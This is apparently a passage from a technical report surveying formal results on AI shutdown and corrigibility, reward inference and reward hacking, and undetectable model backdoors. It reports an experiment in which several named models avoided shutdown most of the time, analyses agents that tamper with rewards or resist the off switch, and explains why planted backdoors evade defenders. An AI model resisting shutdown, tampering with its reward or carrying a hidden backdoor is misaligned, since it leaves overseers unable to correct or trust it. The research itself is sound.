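Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U might be positive and might be negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two examples about booking a hotel, the first from Stuart Russell. In the *doubtful booking*, U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the agent waits, there is a 60% chance that the human approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. In the *promising booking*, U is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 40.5, so even a confident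 agent gains a little by waiting.

### Dropping the premises

In each example below, one premise fails and the agent no longer strictly prefers to wait. The last example comes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), and the others were worked out for this report.

| Premise dropped | Example | Waiting | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human is rational | Doubtful booking; the human tosses a coin | 5 | 10 |
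| The agent doesn't know whether U is positive or negative | The booking is worth either 5 or 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Asking is free | Promising booking; asking costs 1 | 39.5 | 40 |
| The agent values outcomes as the human does | Doubtful booking; the agent values it 50 higher | 48 | 60 |
| The human observes everything the agent does | File Deletion Game | 1 | 1.75 |

Waiting can still be best when the human isn't perfectly rational. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Let G be the average of max(U, 0) and L the average of max(−U, 0). Waiting is best as long as ε is below min(G, L)/(G + L). This limit is about 31% for the doubtful booking but only about 1.2% for the promising one, as Neth found. Neth also points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident agent will not wait. If the theorem is to cover every agent, the rationality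 premise therefore cannot be weakened even to the condition that the human errs at most once in a million times.

This undermines one attraction of the off-switch game, which is that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. With a fallible human, whether the agent waits depends on its initial probabilities, which Neth thinks are presumably just as hard to get right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who is more likely to err when little is at stake. If the agent's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is σ² × s − |μ| × c. Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action increases with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. They give an example where the agent shouldn't wait, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler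 to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

When the human is rational, uncertainty is necessary only for the agent to strictly prefer waiting. An agent that is certain of U is indifferent between waiting and doing what it already thinks best. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this agent's incentive to wait as positive, but the incentive is zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, however, that an agent facing a fallible human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

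### Does the agent have to value information?

Waiting looks like a way to learn what the human wants. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Neth argues that AI agents may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that has no precise probabilities, sometimes prefers not to receive free information. Correct updating is also computationally intractable, and a sophisticated agent would realise that it might update incorrectly.

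In the original game, however, this premise is redundant, according to a check made for this report. The human's decision takes effect automatically, so whatever U turns out to be, waiting yields at least as much as acting or switching off. Even an agent that considers only the worst case waits, since the worst case for the doubtful booking is 0 if it waits and −40 if it acts.

The premise becomes necessary if the agent hears the answer and then decides for itself, a distinction Neth draws in a footnote. Suppose an agent with the promising booking expects to misread the answer 2% of the time and act on the mistake. Asking is then worth 39.68, so the agent books without asking.

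### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game, only the human knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and only the agent knows whether some code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

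If the agent always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the human already has all the agent's relevant information, or if the agent can report everything it observes, so the human doesn't need to observe everything. In this game, reporting everything would raise the average to 2.

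Smaller improvements in information or communication can make the agent wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the human sees only the first digit, and the average is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan has the agent run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. In other games, giving the agent one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

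### Soares and colleagues on combining two goals

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that most negative results about shutdown leave out the option of waiting. It models shutdown as a game in which the agent can block shutdown, cause it or defer to the human.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a utility function that meets five requirements. Four come from the shutdown problem in the previous section, counting "don't prevent a button press" and "don't cause one" as separate requirements. The fifth is that any machines the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. In their simplest proposal, the agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if someone does.

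They prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the shutdown payoff is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. Suppose, as an invented example, that the normal goal yields 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but the normal goal then yields only 9. It prevents the press if the shutdown payoff is below 7.75, causes it if the payoff is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between. The two theorems therefore rule out only badly chosen payoffs. As the agent has to give up less to manipulate the button, the range narrows towards 10, which is the value Soares and colleagues recommend for such simple cases.

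A fixed payoff stops working when the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a version of Armstrong's correcting term, which keeps the two cases equal. Before any press, the resulting agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, which causes two problems:

- Suppose a coin toss will yield 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because if nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads.
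- If the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a tiny cost to make the machinery obey shutdown commands.

Soares and colleagues suspect that no simple combination of the two utility functions works, but they don't prove it. The second problem does yield a small impossibility theorem, stated here, that three conditions cannot all hold: the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of its normal goal until someone presses the button; it builds only obedient machines; and disobedient machines serve the normal goal slightly better. Any two can hold if the third is dropped, because the agent can build obedient machines even though they serve its goal slightly less well, it can build disobedient machines, or the two kinds can serve the goal equally well.

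They also doubted that uncertainty would solve the problem. An agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist programmers who want it to stop drugging people. Here too, the agent and the human value outcomes differently.

### A no-go result about single rewards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a more general result about the same five requirements. The agent maximises a single reward, added up over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. The environment includes three things:

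- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
- catastrophic states, in which the reward is positive although humans consider them bad.

No such reward, therefore, meets all five requirements in every environment of this kind. The proof has three parts. First, the agent refuses to shut down whenever it expects a positive total reward from continuing. Second, it tampers whenever it can, because nothing else yields as much reward. Third, it enters a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a large enough reward.

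According to a check made for this report, the catastrophic states are redundant. The proof treats the tampering step itself as giving the high reward, so the agent tampers even when asked to shut down, which alone violates the requirements. If the step could carry a large penalty, a single reward could deter tampering everywhere except in the catastrophic states, where the result requires all rewards to be positive. Nayebi also shows that one framework assumption is redundant, because the result still holds when what happens next depends on the whole history.

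To avoid the no-go result, Nayebi proposes replacing the single reward with five ranked rewards, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. But the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, which is itself a single reward. The proposal avoids the result because its setting has no tampering action, so it doesn't show that the single-reward premise is necessary. Nayebi gives no examples showing that the other premises are necessary either. Even separate rewards wouldn't avoid the result if tampering could raise the highest-ranked one.

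Because this agent is rewarded for waiting itself, it waits even when acting would be better for the human. This reward also violates Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button. Nayebi's guarantee for several rounds also has a demanding premise. One of its safety margins must exceed 8αγ/(1 − γ), where α is the weight on low impact, but that margin is at most α. As stated, the guarantee therefore applies only if γ is below 1/9, which means that each round counts less than a ninth as much as the one before.

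Nayebi also proves that obeying shutdown commands doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Three conditions from *Human Control* (2023) together do guarantee one: the agent obeys, the human orders shutdown whenever continuing looks worse (vigilance), and shutting down immediately is not harmful on average (caution). In Nayebi's counterexample, the human always approves an action worth −2, although shutting down is worth −1. This violates both vigilance and caution, so it doesn't show that either is necessary. To separate the conditions, this report adds the following cases, in which the action is always worth −2.

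| Condition dropped | Value of shutting down | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0 | The human orders shutdown and the agent acts anyway | −2 |
| Vigilance | 0 | The human approves the action | −2 |
| Caution | −1 | The human orders shutdown and the agent obeys | −1 |

### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what an agent will do in a situation unlike any it met in training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, defined by a reward for each state, and that all goals consistent with its behaviour in training are equally likely. In the new situation, the agent can either shut down, which leads to a final state that it visits once, or move on to states that it can visit repeatedly.

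The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with that of a repeatable state. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a reward that the agent collects at every step is worth ten times a single one. Under some goal, shutdown yields 20 and each of three repeatable states yields 1 per step. The agent shuts down, because 20 is more than 10. After a swap, staying on is worth 200 and shutdown 1. The new goal is just as consistent with training, because the agent visited none of these states then. Each goal under which the agent shuts down has three such counterparts under which it stays on, one for each repeatable state, and no two goals share a counterpart. So the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 3/4, or n/(n + 1) when there are n repeatable states.

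Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions that they would like future work to relax, including the random choice of goal. Two witnesses, made up here, show that the theorem needs at least two of them:

- *Random choice.* If training always produces the goal that gives shutdown 20, the agent always shuts down.
- *Non-negative rewards.* If all rewards lie between −2 and −1, shutdown costs at most 2, while staying on costs at least 10.

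The same argument works when the goals aren't equally likely. If each swapped goal is at least c times as likely as the original, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least cn/(1 + cn). When c is 1/100, this bound is about 3% for three repeatable states and 91% for a thousand.

### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad examines whether results like these support the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad finds that each of four arguments for this claim needs more premises.

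*Staying on helps with almost any goal.* An agent may have several goals, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. The argument therefore needs a premise about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each.

*Some models already resist shutdown.* Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

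*Thornley's First Theorem.* Thorstad points out that an agent may prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down, much as a dog drops something it wants to eat when told to. The request can change the agent's beliefs by giving it evidence that continuing would be dangerous. The agent may also care about respecting requests, in which case it violates Thornley's condition about button manipulation.

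The change in beliefs doesn't refute the theorem. If the agent now prefers shutdown, the theorem implies that it will cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Thornley counts this as a failure, but Thorstad doesn't, because an agent about to do great harm should perhaps encourage its own shutdown.

The change in beliefs is also not enough by itself to make the agent shut down, as an example made up for this report shows. Suppose an agent expects to discover 10 facts, each worth 1, if it stays on, and a shutdown request convinces it that staying on carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it values a catastrophe at −1,000, staying on is worth −40.5, so it prefers to shut down. If it cares only about facts, staying on is still worth 9.5. To get from Thornley's theorem to a catastrophe, one must therefore assume that the agent either fails to learn from the request or cares too little about the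 harm. Thorstad thinks this assumption goes well beyond Thornley's claim that agents won't always do what we want.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible because models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the calculation above, this objection succeeds only if training favours goals that accept shutdown by a factor larger than the number of repeatable states.

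Thorstad warns that a mistaken diagnosis may draw money and research towards the wrong problems and lead to designs that sacrifice performance for safety, such as Thornley's neutral agents. Thorstad compares these agents to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. That person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs. Even so, in the coin game from the previous section, an agent that chooses between the two lengths with equal probability and plays each as well as possible collects at least half the maximum on average.

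The earlier paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) contains a possible reply to Thorstad's argument about requests. It describes the shutdown button as a last resort for when an agent has already refused a correction, and says the button should work even if the designers made large errors in the agent's rewards or initial beliefs. On this view, designers can't rely on the agent's respect for human preferences, because that may be what has failed. Thorstad would answer that someone still has to show how likely such a failure is before deciding how much performance to give up to guard against it.

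## Inferring values from behaviour: what the negative theorems assume

In the off-switch game, the human's decision reveals what they want because they are rational. *Inverse reinforcement learning* extends this idea from one decision to behaviour in general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that explains behaviour already observed.

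Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early formulation of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function to pursue. A system that copies an expert driver can use any reward function that reproduces the driving. But a system meant to help people get what they want needs their actual reward function, and people often fail to get what they want.

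### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each state. The planner therefore contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

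Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, but it would hold without this assumption, since an observer who knew less could rule out fewer planner-reward pairs.

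Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons and a person always presses the one for tea. This is an environment with one state and two actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and here they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: presses tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
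| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

Under the indifferent pair the person doesn't care what they drink, under the greedy pair they want tea, and under the anti-greedy pair they want coffee. The greedy pair is the natural reading here, but only because nothing happens after the drink. Applied to a commuter, it would imply that the person enjoys walking to the station and boarding the train for their own sake, and has no interest in arriving.

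An assistant that knows only the policy can't guarantee a good result. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever the assistant does, it might lose at least half as much as the worst policy could. At the machine, always serving tea loses 2 if tea is worth −1 and coffee is worth 1. Tossing a coin to choose the drink loses at most 1 on average, which is half as much.

The theorem doesn't depend on planners that ignore rewards. Someone who wants coffee but thinks the labels are swapped will also press tea. More generally, if rewards depend only on which state a person reaches, any policy is optimal for someone who believes that its actions lead to the best state and all others lead to the worst. This construction, which is new here, shows that the premise "any planner is possible" can be weakened to "people are rational but may believe anything". *The Limits of Predicting Agents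 from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem: behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, which limits how well anyone can predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

### Does simplicity help?

The usual response to a theorem like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They call a programming language *c-reasonable* if a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, never add more than c bits in total. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be:

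1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now outputs π.
3. Add an instruction to turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "always return π, with reward 0". The whole program is at most c bits longer than the original.

They also prove that the lengths of a pair (p, R) and its negative (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits. The planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). If (p, R) is the truth about someone, (−p, −R) therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour.

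Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three informal arguments. First, a realistic planner must contain a lot of numerical detail about biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people, and within one person over time, so a pair that matches them contains information that the policy doesn't. Third, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. The second argument depends on defining the right pair as one that agrees with human judgement. If there is an independent fact about what someone values, the variation may only show that some judges are wrong.

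The proved results are weaker than they may seem. By this report's own calculation, if a prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. So unless c is very small, a simplicity prior could still strongly favour the true pair over its negative, or the reverse. The conjecture matters more for the degenerate pairs, because if the true pair is thousands of bits longer than they are, the prior practically excludes it.

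### Four premises and their witnesses

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example to show why one of their premises, that the language is reasonable, is needed. One could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. The simplest pair would then be the true one. In most uses of a simplicity prior, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually outweigh the prior. Here the choice matters however much data there is, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

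The other witnesses in this table were assembled for this report.

| Premise dropped | Witness at the drinks machine |
|---|---|
| Any planner is possible | We know that the person chooses noisily, in a specific way, and they press tea 80% of the time |
| Behaviour is the only evidence | The person truthfully reports their rewards |
| The prior depends only on program length | The prior strongly favours planners that earn a lot of reward |
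| The language is reasonable | The shortest program stands for the true pair |

In the noisy case, the person chooses each drink with probability proportional to e^(reward/λ), where λ measures how random their choices are. They choose tea four times as often as coffee, so tea's reward is λ ln 4 higher. If we know λ, we know exactly how much more they like tea.

All four premises are necessary, but each witness relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the planner or the reward that observation can't establish. For example, we have to assume that the person is noisy rather than perverse, or that their reports are truthful. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must already share some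 normative assumptions.

### When the planner is known

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observed agent is optimal and separate two reasons why its reward may still be unclear. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what is optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless. The second is that one environment may not reveal enough. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to one place may also like another place along the way.

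More environments solve the second problem. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states and let the experimenter design the environments:

- To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. The winners meet in the next environment, as in a knockout tournament. The worst state is found in the same way.
- In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which reveals what the state is worth.

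One environment can test many states at once, so about 27 environments are enough to measure the rewards of 1,000 states to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest reward. The method works for every reward function except a constant one, under which any behaviour is optimal.

Real experimenters seldom have this much control. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose noisily, as in the table above, but also plan ahead. They prove that one policy fits a different reward function for every way of assigning long-term values to states:

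r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here v(s) is the long-term value of state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The sum covers all possible next states s′. The policy doesn't reveal v, because an action may be attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to. Someone who goes to work every day may enjoy the work or want the pay.

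A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or a different environment, can separate these explanations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly when this works. Suppose two environments have the same finite sets of states and actions, and let |S| be the number of states. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors. In each environment we observe an agent that maximises the same reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. We can then recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix with one row of blocks

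[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for each action a has rank 2|S| − 1.

The proof sets the two agents' formulas for r equal, which gives linear equations in the 2|S| unknown long-term values. These equations have rank 2|S| − 1 because they never determine the additive constant.

If only the discount factors differ, Rolland and colleagues have a simpler test. They subtract every other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stack the differences. The stack must have rank |S| − 1. As an example not taken from their paper, suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other. The difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required. If both actions had the same effect, the rank would be 0 and the reward would remain ambiguous.

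If part of the environment changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of agents is enough to infer their values fully. For example, if nobody can influence the weather, how much someone enjoys sunshine for its own sake may not affect any of their choices. Being unable to infer this preference is harmless until someone builds a machine that can change the weather.

### Learning the planner from data

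Observing a person in varied environments doesn't help if their planner is unknown, because (−p, −R) matches their behaviour in every environment. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests which additional assumptions make it possible to learn a planner. Shah and colleagues simulated 12 people navigating small grids. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, inconsistent over time, or wrong about risks. They trained a neural network to imitate each person's planning, assuming that the person plans the same way on similar tasks. They then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward those plans earned.

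| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start with a near-optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning from scratch assumes nothing about how rational the person is. The rewards it infers are almost useless, but it predicted behaviour better than the other methods. For an optimal person in new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, while no other method exceeded 64%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, because a planner and a reward can together predict behaviour well even when the reward is wrong.

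Shah and colleagues found mixed results overall, because the network planned imprecisely. With an exact planner, the score for an optimal person rose from about 87% to 98%. But the exact planner averaged only 72% over all 12 simulated people, well below the two best methods. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also discusses learning how people behave from cases where their rewards are known, and concludes that methods using only behaviour can't avoid strong assumptions.

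### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine which errors are harmless. They count an inferred reward as correct if it ranks all policies as the true reward does. If assuming a planner f always gives a correct reward when f is the true planner, it also does so when the true planner is g, provided that g acts on each reward as f would act on some reward that ranks policies the same way. At the drinks machine, a wrong value of λ is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

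Other errors can be serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in the planner can cause a very large error in the reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1. In an example made for this report, a noisy person would choose tea over coffee 51% of the time, but a small unmodelled bias lowers this to 49%. The inferred preference reverses, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1. But the distance does not reflect how much is at stake. The person likes tea only 0.04λ more than coffee, so serving the wrong drink does them little harm if λ is small.

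Most of this work also assumes that a person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the rewards of someone who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than noisy optimality. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises training language models on human ratings because it treats users as all-knowing, when they may hold false beliefs and learn more readily from positive feedback. A model can then gain approval by repeating what the user already believes.

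### Optimising a reward that is nearly right

An agent trained on an inferred reward that is close to the true one may still score badly on the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some policy scores strictly higher than another under one reward and strictly lower under the other. The paper proves that no two reward functions meet all four conditions below. The table gives a witness for each condition, using a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room. The paper discusses the proxies (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and we added the others.

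| Condition dropped | Proxy rewards for the three rooms | Policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For some policy, all small changes to its probabilities are also allowed | 1, 1, 0 | Each room always or never |
| Neither reward gives every policy the same value | 0, 0, 0 | Any probabilities |
| The rewards are not hackable | 1, 0, 0 | Any probabilities |
| The rewards rank some policies differently | 2, 2, 2 | Any probabilities |

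The condition on policies is the one that matters in practice, because a designer who drops it can still use an informative proxy that differs from the true reward. With the proxy (1, 1, 0), a robot that cleans each room always or never can't gain proxy reward while losing true reward. Any proxy gain requires cleaning more of the attic and bedroom, and the robot gives up at most the kitchen in exchange. This no longer holds if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic and bedroom has a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 2. Cleaning all three rooms, but skipping the attic 1% of the time, has a proxy value of 1.99 and a true value of 2.99, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it is the better policy.

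The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions differ in a way that affects how they rank policies, some small change to a policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other. A set of policies with volume includes policies that differ by such a change, but a finite set may not. Allowing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out these changes, because those sets still have volume.

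For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues claimed that every reward function has an informative, unhackable proxy that ranks some policies differently, provided that at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the frequencies with which the policies take each action do not all lie on a single line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them, a proxy must agree, disagree or be indifferent, and in none of these cases does it have all the properties claimed. With the added premise, the theorem holds.

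The same paper extends the impossibility to agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of the environment. Value isn't a weighted sum of transition probabilities, so the original proof doesn't apply, and the paper gives a more general one that covers both cases. For wrong models, however, even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that an informative model avoiding the problem exists.

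Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking, and their definition counts even the smallest reversal in how two rewards rank a pair of policies. A calculation made for this report shows how small the resulting loss can be for inferred rewards. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and each inferred reward is within 0.01 of the true one, as Amin and Singh's method can ensure after rescaling. The two rewards will usually be hackable over all stochastic policies. But each policy's total is off by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), so if the inferred reward ranks the worse of two policies higher, choosing that policy loses less than 0.02/(1 − γ), or 2% of the highest possible total.

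## Hardness assumptions behind undetectable backdoors

A company that trains a model for someone else could tamper with it by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control the model's answers. In the most studied kind, whoever holds a secret key can reverse the model's answer to an input by changing the input slightly. A bank that pays another company to train a model for judging loan applications would want to rule this out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings the bank can't, provided that certain computational problems are hard.

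This is a *conditional impossibility* because its proof assumes that these problems are hard, which nobody has proved. That assumption is a premise, but we can't test it with a witness in the usual way. We can look for a case where transitivity fails because some relations are transitive and others aren't, but "this problem has no fast solution" is either true or false and doesn't vary from case to case. If it is true, the theorem stays true when we delete the assumption, so the assumption is redundant in the sense used so far, even if nobody can prove the theorem without it. It is more useful to ask whether the conclusion implies the assumption. If it does, no weaker assumption could support the same conclusion.

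### One-way functions and learning with errors

An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. A *one-way function* can be computed efficiently, but given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. The traditional candidate is multiplying two large primes.

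If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that efficient algorithms can check but can't always find. Inverting a one-way function is such a problem, because anyone can check a proposed input by computing the function. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist, since a problem might be hard in the worst case but easy for typical inputs.

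*Learning with errors* is the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. For example, suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 7, and we count modulo 17, so that 17 becomes 0. The true value of 3x + 5y is 13, but the equation we are given says 3x + 5y = 14. The true value of 2x + 9y is 3, but we are given 2x + 9y = 2. School algebra would recover the secret if the equations were exact, but no efficient method is known when they contain errors and there are hundreds of unknowns.

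Some versions of this problem are at least as hard as two problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that efficient quantum algorithms can't solve both. This assumption implies that one-way functions exist, but nobody has shown the reverse.

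### Queries and weights

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from one that honest training would have produced. More precisely, the algorithm's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the problem's size. What the defender can see makes a large difference:

| What the defender sees | Models covered | Assumption |
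|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any model | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features, with only the output layer trained | The two lattice problems are not both easy |
| All weights and the training data | A similar network with ReLU units, which replace negative values by 0 | It is hard to detect a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of random data |

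The assumption about one-way functions is unnecessary when the defender can only make queries. Another theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows, without any hardness assumption, that any neural network can be given a backdoored version that agrees with the original on any given input with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where the trainer chooses n. By a calculation made for this report, a defender who makes q queries has at most a q/2ⁿ chance of noticing a difference. If n is 128, a defender who makes a million queries has less than a 10⁻³² chance. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because only the number of queries matters. The limit on queries is a framework assumption, implied by the word "efficient".

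The theorem about queries also states that seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. As formally defined, this property doesn't require one-way functions either. The definition compares people who have seen such inputs with people who have only the model's code. If anyone can get the key from the code, seeing the inputs gives no advantage.

Goldwasser and colleagues mention alongside the theorem that one-way functions provide a stronger guarantee, under which even someone who can read the model's code can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does imply that one-way functions exist, by an argument that is new in this report. Suppose the original model gives every input the same answer. The backdoored model is an easily computed function of the trainer's random choices. Anyone who could reverse that function would find choices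 that lead to the same model, and those choices would give them a working key. The key yields two inputs with different answers, so the backdoored model differs from the original on at least one of them. Finding such an input would break the guarantee, so the function must be one-way.

### Would detection be possible without one-way functions?

If one-way functions didn't exist, a defender who can read the weights could detect the backdoors in the last two rows of the table. The standard cryptographic argument supposes that a coin toss decides whether training is honest or backdoored. The weights are then an easily computed function of the coin toss and the other random choices in training. Without one-way functions, the defender could reverse this function to sample random choices that would have produced these weights, and see which kind of training they usually involve.

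This works only if the two procedures tend to produce different weights. Here they do, since a defender with unlimited time could find the key by searching. Undetectability in these two rows therefore depends entirely on the limit on the defender's computing power.

The lattice assumption is sufficient but may not be necessary. The result for ReLU networks uses a different assumption, so backdoors that are undetectable from the weights might still exist if lattice problems turned out to be easy.

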